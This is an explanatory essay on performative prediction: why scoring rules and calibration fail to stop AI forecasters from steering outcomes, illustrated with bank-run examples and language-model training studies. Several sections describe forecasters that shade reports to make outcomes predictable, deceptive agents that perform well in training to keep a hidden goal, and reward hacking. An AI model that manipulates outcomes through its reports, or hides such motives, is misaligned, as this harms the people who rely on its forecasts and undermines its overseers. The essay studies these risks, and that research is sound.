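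With three outcomes, even impractical rules can't guarantee accurate reports if the designer knows only the maximum slope L. For every proper rule, there is some response function under which every best report is off by more than a certain amount, which is proportional to L when L is small.

The proof uses a third outcome because, with only two, a report can only move up or down. With three, the possible forecasts form a triangle, and G is a surface above it with contour lines. The score for a report is the height of the tangent plane at that report, measured above the resulting probabilities. This plane is level along the contour, so shifting the report in that direction lowers the score only slightly. If the shift also moves the probabilities in the direction in which G rises, the forecaster gains by misreporting, whatever G the designer chooses.

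### Audits and fixed payments

Another approach is to punish misreporting directly. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) treats the probability the event had before the forecast as the honest report. Chan adds an audit to the score, with an expected penalty that grows as the report moves away from that probability.

Chan considers two ways the public might respond. In the "drift" model, the event's probability moves partway towards the forecast, as in the election example. In the "reversion" model, a confident forecast pulls the probability back towards 0.5, perhaps because supporters of a sure winner stay at home.

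In neither model can audits make a strictly proper score reward full honesty, however heavy the penalty, unless the original probability is 0, 0.5 or 1. A small misreport brings a gain roughly proportional to its size, but the audit penalty, like the penalty for inaccuracy, starts out almost flat. Heavier audits do reduce the distortion. If the expected audit penalty is k/2 times the squared misreport, the best report in the drift model under the quadratic rule is

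p + α(2p − 1)/(k + 2 − 4α),

where p is the original probability and α the slope, as long as the denominator is positive and the result lies between 0 and 1. For the election, this gives 0.767 without audits, 0.725 with k = 2 and 0.704 with k = 20.

In the reversion model the distortion goes the other way. If the original probability is 0.7 and there is no audit, the best report under the quadratic rule is about 0.648, which makes the event's probability 0.683. The forecaster understates the favorite's chances because a bolder forecast would make the race closer. Chan's numerical results also show that the best choice of rule depends on how the public responds, so a designer who doesn't know the response can't tell which of these rules to use. In the reversion model, the quadratic and spherical rules, both standard, produced smaller distortions than the logarithmic rule, but in the drift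 model no rule was best at every probability.

Chan's solution is to stop rewarding accuracy. The forecaster receives a fixed payment minus the audit penalty, so the only way to earn more is to report the original probability. Chan admits that this assumes a great deal. The audit has to be sensitive to how far the report is from the original probability, but an inaccurate forecast may look as plausible as an accurate one. It is also unclear how to impose the penalty on an algorithm, and a forecaster that doesn't already know the probability needs some reason to learn it. An auditor who could measure the misreport exactly would already know the original probability, and so would have little need for a forecaster.

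### Scoring the error without the uncertainty

The split in the election table suggests another remedy, which is to penalize the forecaster for misreporting but not for uncertainty. The forecaster would then gain nothing by making the result more predictable. But we can't separate the two parts of the penalty using a single outcome, since a candidate given a 70 percent chance of winning could lose because the forecast was bad or because of bad luck.

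Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, show that several outcomes can. Suppose that n similar events follow the same forecast p, and a share s of them happen. Their estimate of the squared misreport is

(s − p)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1).

The subtraction removes the part of the squared difference that comes from chance. With two events, the formula reduces to the product of the two errors. After a forecast of 0.7, the penalty is 0.09 if both events happen, 0.49 if neither does, and −0.21 if only one does. Any single penalty is a poor guide to the forecaster's honesty, but if the events are independent, the average is exactly (p − f(p))². In the election example, the expected penalty is 0.0028 for a report of 0.767 and zero for a report of 0.7, so the honest report is best.

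Boeken and colleagues prove that this works for any number of events for which the estimate exists, because noise in the score doesn't affect a forecaster that maximises its expected score. They also prove that ordinary scores can't achieve this in general, even for forecasts conditional on an action. Their method needs repeated events that respond to the forecast in the same way and are otherwise independent. A presidential election happens only once. There are many banks, but panics spread between them. If two banks tend to fail together, the product of the errors also includes the covariance of their outcomes, so the forecaster could lower its expected penalty by choosing a report that makes the banks less likely to fail or survive together.

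### Why calibration misses the choice between fixed points

These remedies are all meant to bring the report closer to an honest one, but when there are several fixed points, the forecaster can still choose among them.

A proper score often gives the forecaster a reason to prefer one fixed point over another. Because G is convex, a fixed point that lies between two others never has the highest score of the three. In the bank example, the quadratic rule gives 0.1 and 0.9 the same score and 0.6 a much lower one. The exponential rule G′(p) = e^(Kp) breaks the tie in favor of 0.9, so it would make the forecast nearly accurate and the run very likely. A designer could reverse the curve to favor 0.1, but would have to know in advance which outcome is better for every question. The reversed rule would also favor the wrong outcome if somebody asked whether the bank will survive. Boeken and colleagues'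 penalty is zero at all three fixed points, so it removes the incentive to prefer one but doesn't determine which the forecaster will choose. Some methods of repeated retraining also lead to fixed points without rewarding one over another.

Calibration doesn't reveal this choice. A forecaster who always reports 0.1 for such banks is as well calibrated as one who always reports 0.9, but over 1,000 banks the second forecaster causes about 800 more runs.

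Checking calibration catches the misreporting in the earlier examples. If a forecaster reports 1 for every bank and runs occur at 94.6 percent of them, anyone who keeps a record will notice. But correcting the forecast doesn't undo the steering. If the developers publish 0.946 instead of 1, depositors respond to the new number and the probability of a run falls to 0.926. If they publish 0.926, it falls to 0.915. Further corrections bring it towards 0.9, where the forecasts are calibrated but nine in ten banks still fail.

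The Brier score, which Foster and Hart recommend over calibration for judging expertise, distinguishes the two forecasters but favors the one whose forecasts lead to more bank runs. The forecaster who always reports 0.9 has an average squared error of 0.09, compared with 0.24 for the one who always reports 0.6, but reporting 0.9 leads to 300 more runs per 1,000 banks.

A forecaster can also be well calibrated without exploiting its influence to get a better score. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* gives an example in which the event's probability is one percentage point above any forecast up to 0.5 and one percentage point below any higher forecast. No single forecast is correct, but a forecaster can choose at random between 0.5 and a number just above it. The event then happens about half the time, and no test that treats nearly identical forecasts alike will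 find a significant error. The average squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible in this example. A forecaster who always reported 0, or always reported 1, would have an error of only 0.01.

Medical researchers have found a similar problem in models that predict patient outcomes. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) shows that a model can accurately distinguish high-risk from low-risk patients even after it leads doctors to make decisions that harm a group of patients, because the harm makes its predictions come true. The paper also shows that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it has not changed outcomes and is therefore useless for guiding treatment.

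Developers could test for steering better by comparing published forecasts with withheld ones than by checking calibration after publication alone. Suppose a forecaster gives each bank in a group a 0.9 chance of a run, and its developers publish the forecast for some of the banks and withhold it for the others. If runs happen at 90 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second, publishing the forecast has changed the outcome. But the test can't show that the forecaster chose its forecast in order to change the outcome. An honest forecaster will also fail the test whenever people respond to forecasts and the only correct public forecast differs from the rate of runs that would have occurred without one.

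## Predictors that agree on weather and differ where forecasts matter

A forecaster trained only on rain learns some procedure for turning what it knows into a report. Several procedures give the same reports about rain but very different ones about a bank run, so, as Hudson and Treutlein observed, the training data don't determine how the forecaster will behave later.

### Why rain cannot separate them

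Three types of predictor are enough to make the argument. The first is the consequence-aware predictor. The second, the consequence-blind predictor, chooses its report as if the report had no effects. The third, the counterfactual predictor, forecasts what would happen if nobody saw its report, as Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle does.

On a day when the chance of rain is 0.7 whatever anyone forecasts, all three predictors report 0.7. The consequence-aware predictor looks for the report with the highest expected score, which for rain is the honest one. The consequence-blind predictor reports its estimate. The counterfactual predictor estimates the chance of rain in a world where its report stays hidden, which is the same. All three therefore get the same score whether or not it rains, on this day and every other day in the data.

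Someone who thought before training that a consequence-blind predictor was twice as likely to emerge as a consequence-aware one should therefore still think so afterwards, however many forecasts the training included. Evidence shifts the odds between two hypotheses only if it is more likely under one than the other, and the evidence from training is equally likely under both.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) reaches the same conclusion about language models trained on historical text. Such a model's predictions never influenced the text, so training neither rewards nor penalizes the model for taking its own influence into account.

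### Three predictors and one bank

Suppose also that, in the bank-run example, the chance of a run is 0.2 if nobody publishes a forecast. The other figures follow from the response function used earlier, which has fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9.

| Predictor | Report | Chance of a run after publication |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence-aware, maximizing the quadratic score | 1 | 0.946 |
| Consequence-aware, maximizing the logarithmic score | 0.973 | 0.937 |
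| Consequence-aware, reporting only what it believes | 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9 | Same as the report |
| Counterfactual | 0.2 | 0.158 |
| Consequence-blind, expecting depositors to see no forecast | 0.2 | 0.158 |
| Consequence-blind, expecting them to see a number drawn evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Consequence-blind, expecting them to see the forecast of an identical model | 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9 | Same as the report |

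The consequence-blind predictor has no single answer because ignoring its own influence doesn't determine what depositors will read. Its model of the world may include a newspaper that publishes a certain AI's forecasts, without identifying that AI as itself. If it models the AI accurately, it predicts a copy of itself that is predicting another copy, and the chain is consistent only at a fixed point. Hudson and Treutlein find this less worrying than a predictor that picks a fixed point to serve an objective, but still worrying because nobody knows which fixed point the predictor would reach. The chain stops if the predictor replaces the AI's forecast with a rough guess, as in the row with 0.49, but someone then has to choose that guess.

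The counterfactual predictor gives a single answer only if it has no rival. Hudson and Treutlein imagine two companies that each own one. Each predictor forecasts what would happen if its own forecast stayed hidden and people read the other's. In the bank example, if one predictor reports 0.2, the other's correct forecast is 0.158. The first predictor's correct forecast then becomes 0.130, and further rounds lead down to 0.1. If the first report is 0.7 instead, the forecasts climb to 0.9. Two counterfactual predictors can therefore arrive at the self-fulfilling forecasts that each was meant to avoid.

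Asking the predictor about a world in which it doesn't exist raises a similar problem, because people in that world would want to build a predictor and ask it the same question. Asking about a world where nobody can build predictors avoids this, but Hudson and Treutlein know of no way to train a predictor for it, and forecasts about a world so different from ours would be less useful to us.

Counterfactual predictors aren't necessarily consequence-blind either. A predictor could understand that it should describe a world where its report is hidden, and still slant the description to influence the real one. Hudson and Treutlein compare this to a person asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman in a fight, who knows the question is about fiction but may still pick the answer that will impress friends. In their view, predicting a counterfactual world adds safety only to the extent that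 it makes the predictor consequence-blind.

### Other questions and other copies

A myopic predictor optimizes only its score on the current question, while a non-myopic one also optimizes its scores on other questions. The two behave alike when forecasting rain, provided that today's forecast doesn't affect tomorrow's question.

Suppose that the predictor gets one more question, with an expected squared error of 0.1, if the bank survives and none if it fails. A non-myopic predictor that adds up its penalties expects to lose 0.059 in total if it reports 1 and 0.170 if it reports 0.03, so it prefers to report 1. If it also gets a bonus of one point for every question answered, it expects a total of 0.99 from reporting 1 and 1.75 from reporting 0.03. It now prefers to report 0.03, because it gets a second bonus if the bank survives. The same bonus would not change the best forecasts on a fixed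 list of rain questions.

Hudson and Treutlein describe two cases. A predictor that minimizes its total inaccuracy would do best by being asked as few questions as possible, while one that maximizes its total accuracy would do best by getting a rapid stream of easy questions. Either predictor could give less accurate answers now to influence which questions it gets later. Hudson and Treutlein think many training procedures may well produce myopia (optimizing only the current prediction) by default, but they know of no way to check for it or make it more likely.

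They also distinguish causal predictors, which consider only the effects of their own report, from acausal predictors, which also treat their report as evidence of what their copies will report. Suppose two newspapers run copies of the same consequence-aware model, and depositors respond to the average of the two forecasts. If a causal predictor expects the other copy to report 0.045, its own best report is also 0.045, which gives an expected quadratic score of −0.079. If it alone switched to 1, its score would fall to about −0.50. An acausal predictor assumes that the other copy will report whatever it does, so it expects that if it reports 1, both will. The bank would then almost certainly fail, and the predictor would get a better score of −0.054.

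Acausal reasoning can also undo the protection that myopia offers. A myopic predictor that reasons acausally might accept a worse score on one question because this choice suggests that its copies, answering other questions, are doing the same for it. When forecasting rain, it would have nothing to coordinate and would behave just like a causal predictor.

### Predict-O-Matic and the self-awareness dispute

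Much of the argument about which predictor to expect goes back to Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), in which people at a company argue about a machine that learns to predict whatever they ask. An intern points out that several different predictions might each come true if announced, so the machine will somehow have to choose between them. A mathematician replies that the machine learns by adjusting its output after each outcome toward what it should have said, not by pursuing reward, so its predictions might settle on a self-fulfilling prophecy, cycle or wander forever.

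The mathematician's point has a counterpart in the formula for the best report, which combines a term for accuracy with a term for making the outcome more predictable. Ordinary gradient training treats the label as given, so each update uses only the accuracy term. On a series of identical banks, small updates would move a forecaster that started below 0.6 toward 0.1 and one that started above 0.6 toward 0.9. Neither would reach 1, the report with the highest score.

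John Maxwell argued in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019) that such a machine wouldn't make self-fulfilling prophecies by default. Maxwell compared learning algorithms to Cartesian dualists, who think the mind is separate from the physical world. The machine might know that a device called the Predict-O-Matic exists without treating that device as itself. It also couldn't use its own answer as an input, because it wouldn't have produced the answer yet. A stock analyst who drafts a column, notices that publishing it would move the price, and looks for a column that would still be correct takes extra steps that the machine wouldn't. Maxwell offered $100 to the first person to explain clearly what could go wrong.

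Evan Hubinger replied that training favors simple models. If predicting the data requires a predictor to model itself, using one copy of its prediction process both to make predictions and to represent itself is simpler than storing two. Maxwell answered that a system doesn't automatically know how it works, any more than people understand neuroscience because they have brains. They didn't settle the matter. Hubinger's argument depends on the data requiring a self-model, which rainfall records don't, although a language model's earlier training text may. Even then, a shared copy explains how a predictor could foresee its own report, but not why it would search for the report that scores best.

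Lukas Finnveden traced part of the disagreement to the training setup. Finnveden agreed that a predictor trained on a fixed archive would probably end up dualist, but expected that training on the outcomes of live predictions would select for predictors that find fixed points. The strength of that pressure depends on the algorithm. An algorithm that tries random changes and keeps whatever scores well responds to the whole score, so in the bank example it would favor 1 over any fixed point.

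The prize went to a commenter called Bunthut, whose example doesn't require the predictor to know itself in detail. Suppose the predictor has the crude belief that the box on the desk makes whichever self-fulfilling prophecy leads to the most paperclips. Someone asks it how likely their digital records are to survive for a century. That depends on how well they protect the records, which depends on the box's forecast. Poorly protected records mean more paper and so more paperclips, so the predictor concludes that the box will give the lowest self-fulfilling probability. The predictor reports that number, which is correct because it is self-fulfilling. The predictor isn't trying to increase paperclips, but its report makes its belief about itself true. In the same way, a predictor that believed it was an alarmist could report 0.9 for the bank and be right.

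Vanessa Kosoy added a model in which the learner doesn't know that its predictions affect outcomes. If it predicts A, A happens 99 percent of the time and B 1 percent. If it predicts B, B always happens. The learner assumes that B has a fixed frequency and predicts B as often as it estimates B happens. If it predicts B 10 percent of the time, B happens 10.9 percent of the time, so it raises its estimate, and it ends up always predicting B. This can happen to a forecaster that keeps learning from outcomes its forecasts have influenced, but not to one frozen after training on rain.

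Maxwell came to accept that a predictor doesn't need self-awareness to make self-fulfilling forecasts. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* (2019) describes a predictor that drafts a story about the future and revises it until it is plausible. If the story includes another machine whose predictions always come true, the predictor will keep revising that machine's forecast and the events that follow it until they agree at a fixed point. Repeated use can have the same effect. If a newspaper asks about the bank every day and the predictor treats yesterday's published forecast as part of the news, its answers can move from 0.2 to 0.158 to 0.130 and on toward 0.1, as they did with two rival predictors.

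### The case for expecting a plain predictor

The most straightforward reason for optimism is that training on rain never rewards a forecaster for steering outcomes, so any tendency to steer must have come from somewhere else. Steven Byrnes recalls in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (2021) that a first attempt at original work on AI safety, in a post Byrnes no longer thought much of, was partly premised on the hope that purely predictive training might be safe.

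Hudson and Treutlein also argue that truthful reporting is simpler than score maximizing. Both a truthful reporter and a score maximizer have to estimate the probabilities, but the score maximizer must also work out which report will score best. When forecasting rain, this extra calculation never changes the answer, so training does not reward it. The two would differ on a question with fixed points at 80 and 30 percent. The score maximizer would choose 80, because more extreme forecasts score better, while the truthful reporter would have no preference. Something would still have to break the tie for the truthful reporter, and in the bank example the tiebreaker would determine whether the bank survives.

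Hubinger and colleagues compare a predictor with a deceptive agent, meaning a system with some other goal that predicts well during training only to preserve that goal. The usual argument for expecting deception depends on the intended goal being complicated. "Satisfy human preferences" is hard to specify even for a system that already understands the world, so the simpler solution may be an agent that has a simple goal of its own and works out during training what its developers want. Predicting the next observation is a much easier goal to specify. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that predictive models present the easiest problem of this type that they know of.

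However, this comparison doesn't separate the consequence-aware predictor from the consequence-blind one. Hubinger and colleagues class both an agent that minimizes its prediction loss and a plain model of the world as non-deceptive. They point out that a predictor needs some notion of which data stream it is predicting and how that stream continues in new circumstances. For rain, "what the gauge will show" is enough, but for a bank, "what happens after I publish" and "what would have happened if I hadn't" both continue the training data naturally, and it's not obvious that one is simpler. Hubinger and colleagues think it's unclear whether realistic training would favor consequence-blindness.

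### The case against

A capable model can work out that its forecasts influence outcomes without seeing examples of it. It may know that it is a forecasting system, that newspapers print its forecasts and that depositors read newspapers. Hubinger and colleagues note that training text probably includes people and earlier models taking the effects of their forecasts into account when making them, so a language model can learn to do the same by imitation.

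If the model then searches over possible reports for the one likely to score best, even a myopic predictor has an incentive to choose a report that leads to a stable, predictable outcome. Hubinger and colleagues argue that we can't rely on people refusing to bring about a future that looks bad in the forecast, because the forecast would then only have to look good, and even one that looks bad can come true. For example, if a trusted model predicts a falling market, each investor does better by selling, although all of them would have preferred the price to rise.

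Hubinger and colleagues consider asking the model about situations in which its forecast can't matter. People could commit to ignoring the forecast whenever a random number generator gives a certain result, and then ask the model what happens in that case. But the model may find it more likely that something has tampered with the generator, or that other predictors have anticipated its answer and people are acting on their forecasts instead. Questions about the past are safer, as long as the model correctly places itself after the events in question. Even then, the fact that it was built is evidence of how those events turned out, and it might adjust its answers to fit. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the model probably has to predict worlds without any powerful AI.

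Researchers have also seen agents in practice learn goals that differ from the intended ones, which they call goal misgeneralization. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the standard case, a video game agent that received a reward if and only if it collected a coin. During training, collecting the coin coincided with reaching the end of the level, and the agent learned to go to the end whether or not the coin was there. The reward was correct, so the error was entirely in how the agent generalized.

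*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) divides levels into those that distinguish the true goal from its stand-in and those that don't. In one task, a mouse should find cheese but may learn to head for a corner. On distinguishing levels, the mice that did badly at finding cheese were still good at reaching the corner, so they had kept their skills but were using them for the wrong goal. Every rain question is like a non-distinguishing level. The analogy is limited because these agents learned by acting for reward, while a forecaster trained on an archive gets no evidence that its outputs have effects.

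### Whether more rain data could break the tie

Suppose a consequence-aware predictor wrongly models each 10-point increase in its forecast as raising the chance of rain by 0.2 points. When the true chance is 0.7, it reports about 0.704, which worsens its score by roughly 0.00002 per forecast. With enough rain data, training would remove this error. The predictor would then forecast rain perfectly but still shade its forecasts wherever it correctly modeled them as affecting the outcome.

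Adding reliable records of old elections and bank runs doesn't help either. The model's report can't change a recorded result, so all three predictors give the same answer. Separating them requires a question on which their answers differ, such as a sealed forecast of a future bank run, which nobody sees until the outcome is on record. If the chance of a run is 0.2, a counterfactual predictor reports 0.2 and has an expected penalty of 0.16. A consequence-aware predictor may report 1 if it expects the forecast to be read, which raises its expected penalty to 0.80. If it realizes that the forecast is sealed, it will also report 0.2.

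More data might still affect the result indirectly. Longer training could remove calculations that never improve the score, or it could produce a more capable model that is better at working out its own influence. The underdetermination argument doesn't establish which effect would be stronger. Chance may also affect the result. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites earlier work in which retraining the same model from a different random starting point gave the same test performance but different behavior on unfamiliar data. Similarly, two forecasters with identical records on rain could differ in how they make forecasts about a bank. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that developers must study the structure a model has learned as well as its performance.

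### How language models have resolved similar ties

The closest recent evidence comes from *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), in which language models chose a ship and crew for each trading run of a fictional shipping business, either to maximize profit or to follow a charter of rules. The researchers first trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter and others on documents about dispatchers who seek profit. They then trained all the models on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice, much as different kinds of forecaster make the same predictions about rain.

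When the researchers tested a large model, GLM-4.5-Air, on cases where the motives conflicted, its choices depended on the documents it had been trained on earlier. The version trained on charter documents followed the charter 90 percent of the time, and the version trained on profit documents chose profit 92 percent of the time. Similarly, how a language model trained to forecast rain goes on to forecast bank runs might depend on what its earlier training text led it to expect of forecasters.

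The effect was fragile. Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2 percent, with ones that favored the opposite motive. Charter-following fell from 90 to 13 percent in the first model, and profit-seeking fell from 92 to 46 percent in the second. If forecasters respond similarly, a few influenceable outcomes accidentally included in the training data could matter more than a very large number of rain forecasts. A few well-chosen sealed forecasts might have an equally strong effect in the other direction. But choosing a crew by a written rule is simpler than working out the effects of one's own report, and the experiment did not involve publishing forecasts.

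The later training method also mattered. With a different model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points over a control when the researchers then trained on worked examples, but by only 8 points when they used reinforcement learning without written reasoning. In versions that reasoned in writing, the model sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose profit anyway. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* also found that the effects of documents about misaligned AI tended to disappear after reasoning training. Developers therefore can't count on early documents about honest forecasters to determine which kind of predictor training produces.

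Other experiments give little reason to expect that the solution a model finds easiest will be the one its developers wanted. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), the correct option in every training question was labeled A. Every label was accurate, but the models learned to choose answers by position, even on subjects outside the training data. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) traced unintended behavior in Tülu 3, an openly documented model, to similar causes, often an unnoticed correlation in the data. A rain archive could contain such correlations too, for example if every question came from a source that never publishes forecasts.

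Some of the variation may be predictable. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studied models that misbehave broadly after training on a narrow set of bad examples. The models' internal activity before that training helped predict which test questions they would later answer badly. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that the wording of the training prompts also matters, because a model trained to show an unwanted trait shows it less afterwards if the prompts explicitly ask for it, even though the training answers are the same.

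Such findings can depend on accidents of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first found that a few good examples were enough to reverse this kind of misbehavior almost at once. But much of the effect came from differences in response length, and it went away when the lengths were evened out.

Asking a model about its motives may not help either. Baines and colleagues' two charter-trained models endorsed the charter about equally in conversation, though one followed it 90 percent of the time and the other 13 percent. A forecaster might likewise say it would never shade a forecast to influence depositors, whether or not that was true.

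## How far calibration carries from one subject to another

A forecaster trained only on rain and then asked about a bank run would face both a new subject and an outcome that its forecast could affect. Researchers can study the change of subject on its own by asking about new subjects where the forecast can't affect the outcome.

People can lose calibration within a single subject, as The Weather Channel's forecasters did on days when rain was unlikely. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) cites decades of research showing that people can learn to forecast world events better. But they may improve partly by learning more about those events, so this isn't evidence that someone calibrated on one subject will be calibrated on another.

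Language models are easier to study because researchers can train a model on one subject, test it on several others, and compare it with a copy without that training.

### Measuring calibration and ranking

Most of these studies measure expected calibration error. Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by stated confidence and find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the fraction of answers that are right. They then average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. For example, a model might state 90 percent confidence on 50 answers and get 35 right, and state 60 percent on another 50 and get 30 right. The gaps would be 20 points and zero, so the expected calibration error would be 0.10. The calibration part of the Brier score squares the gaps before averaging them.

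Calibration alone doesn't show expertise, so researchers also measure how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. This score, usually called AUROC, is 0.5 if confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, and 1 if it separates them perfectly. It depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving them all would leave it unchanged.

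### Training on one set of questions and testing on others

Developers often train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as an answer the model knows. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had the model also state its confidence, q, and subtracted a Brier penalty from the reward. A right answer then earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q². They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR).

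If an answer has probability p of being right, the model does best to state a confidence of q = p. Its expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p, so it also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right. With the Brier penalty alone, an honest attempt with a 30 percent chance of success would lose 0.21 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would lose nothing. A logarithmic penalty would have the same problem even if right answers still earned a point, because the honest attempt would have an expected reward of −0.31, compared with zero for the deliberately wrong answer.

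Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two passages. In two-thirds of the examples they removed one or both passages, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They then tested it on six other benchmarks covering trivia, mathematics, common sense and graduate-level science.

| Model | Calibration error on the training subject | Calibration error on six other benchmarks | Ranking score on the six |
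|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Trained on correctness alone | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Trained with RLCR | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR roughly halved the untrained model's calibration error on benchmarks outside the training subject, while training on correctness alone increased it. But RLCR's error on those benchmarks was still seven times as high as on the training subject. Damani and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and also found that the model could be highly confident in several contradictory answers to the same question.

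Training on 15,000 math problems instead gave a calibration error of 0.10 on math and 0.25 on five other benchmarks, where the untrained model's error was 0.45. Another version, which was first trained on 500 worked examples that included an analysis of uncertainty, had an error of 0.18 on those five. However, it answered 43.8 percent of their questions correctly, compared with 47.8 percent for the untrained model.

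Chandak and colleagues trained a model to forecast news events and then tested it on established facts. They used language models to turn about 248,000 news articles into about 52,000 questions, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine by a certain date. They trained Qwen3-8B on these and on 2,000 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The resulting model, OpenForecaster, was better calibrated than the original on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, and on two exam-style benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro. Its forecasts for events as late as 2028 were also less inconsistent with one another, by 44 percent on one measure and 19 percent on another. It would be inconsistent, for example, to give an event and its opposite probabilities that don't add up to 100 percent.

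The same researchers found less transfer between question formats. Their score for open-ended forecasts combines accuracy and calibration, and a model that always states zero confidence scores 0. Training on 20,000 yes-or-no questions raised the score only from −0.009 to 0.004, while training on 20,000 open-ended questions raised it to 0.086. Training only on open-ended questions didn't improve yes-or-no forecasts. The two sets of questions came from different sources, so format may not be the only reason for the weak transfer.

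Calibration most clearly failed to carry over in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, where Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B on trivia and other factual questions and tested it on grade-school arithmetic problems.

| Version | Calibration error, factual questions | Calibration error, arithmetic | Ranking score, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, stating confidence directly | 0.420 | 0.322 | 0.538 |
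| Untrained, reasoning first | 0.342 | 0.223 | 0.622 |
| Trained with a Brier reward | 0.157 | 0.333 | 0.669 |
| Trained with an entropy-based reward | 0.072 | 0.032 | 0.667 |

Training with the Brier reward greatly reduced calibration error on factual questions, but on arithmetic the error was slightly higher than the untrained model's. The trained model reasons before it states a confidence, so it's fairer to compare it with the untrained model when that also reasons first. Compared this way, training increased calibration error on arithmetic by half, though it improved the ranking a little.

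The entropy-based reward did much better. For each training question, Jenane and colleagues sampled several answers and measured how much their meanings varied. They used questions where they knew whether the model's answer was right to convert this spread into a probability of error, then rewarded the model for stating a number close to that probability. The result on arithmetic is impressive, but it comes from one model and one unfamiliar subject.

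### Leaving out a scientific field

In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a biological hypothesis was true, given results from up to 16 related experiments. The hypotheses came from three fields: how drugs change gene activity in cancer cells, which genes cancer cells depend on, and which genetic variants are associated with human traits. Two leading models of mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, had Brier scores of 0.288 and 0.277. Both scores are worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 50 percent.

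The researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, to output a probability directly. To test transfer, they trained it on two fields and tested it on the third. They split the improvement in the Brier score into calibration and resolution. Resolution is how much the share of true hypotheses varies from one forecast probability to another. The last two columns give the share of each improvement that remained when the model hadn't trained on the field it was tested on.

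| Field left out | Brier score, untrained | Brier score, trained on the other two | Brier score, trained on all three | Calibration gain kept | Resolution gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug effects | 0.363 | 0.254 | 0.206 | 86% | 10% |
| Gene dependency | 0.286 | 0.234 | 0.171 | 64% | 0% |
| Genetic associations | 0.351 | 0.299 | 0.154 | 58% | −7% |

Most of the calibration gain carried over, but almost none of the gain in resolution did. In two of the three fields, the model was still worse than a forecaster who always said 50 percent. Its root-mean-square calibration error was between 15 and 23 percentage points in the fields it hadn't been trained on. The error had been 29 to 36 points before training, and it was 6 to 10 points after training on all three fields.

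Igoe and colleagues selected the hypotheses so that half of those in each field were true, and they suggest this may explain why calibration carried over. The untrained model's probabilities were generally too low, so learning that about half of hypotheses are true would have helped it in any of the three fields, even if it understood none of the biology. In a field where only one hypothesis in ten is true, a model that gave every hypothesis a 50 percent probability would be too high by 40 percentage points on average.

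A forecaster trained on rain could make the same mistake. If it used the usual frequency of rain to estimate the chance of a run on an unfamiliar bank, its estimate would be far too high, because bank runs are much rarer than rain.

A model can also be well calibrated on average and still respond wrongly to evidence. The model that outputs a probability directly had the best Brier score in the study, but it changed its forecasts about 2.4 times as much as new evidence justified. Such errors may partly cancel out across one mix of questions but not another.

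### Why the results differ

Training can teach a model a correction that suits only one set of questions. The simplest example is temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a fixed number, the temperature, before converting them into probabilities. Suppose a model states 90 percent confidence on yes-or-no questions but is right only 75 percent of the time. A temperature of 2 lowers the stated confidence to 75 percent. On a subject where the model's 90 percent answers are right 90 percent of the time, the same temperature would make it underconfident by 15 points.

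In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with four open models on multiple-choice exam questions. They fitted the temperature either to questions from the same collection or to Alpaca, a general question-answering dataset.

| Model | Calibration error, no correction | Temperature fitted to the same collection | Temperature fitted to Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
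| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.022 | 0.251 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.095 |
| OLMo 2-7B | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.061 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.056 | 0.274 |

The correction fitted to Alpaca made two models worse and helped the other two. Corrections can fail even when the subject changes only slightly. When Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the models on one collection of trivia questions and tested them on another, an existing method for restoring calibration raised the average error from 0.085 to 0.111.

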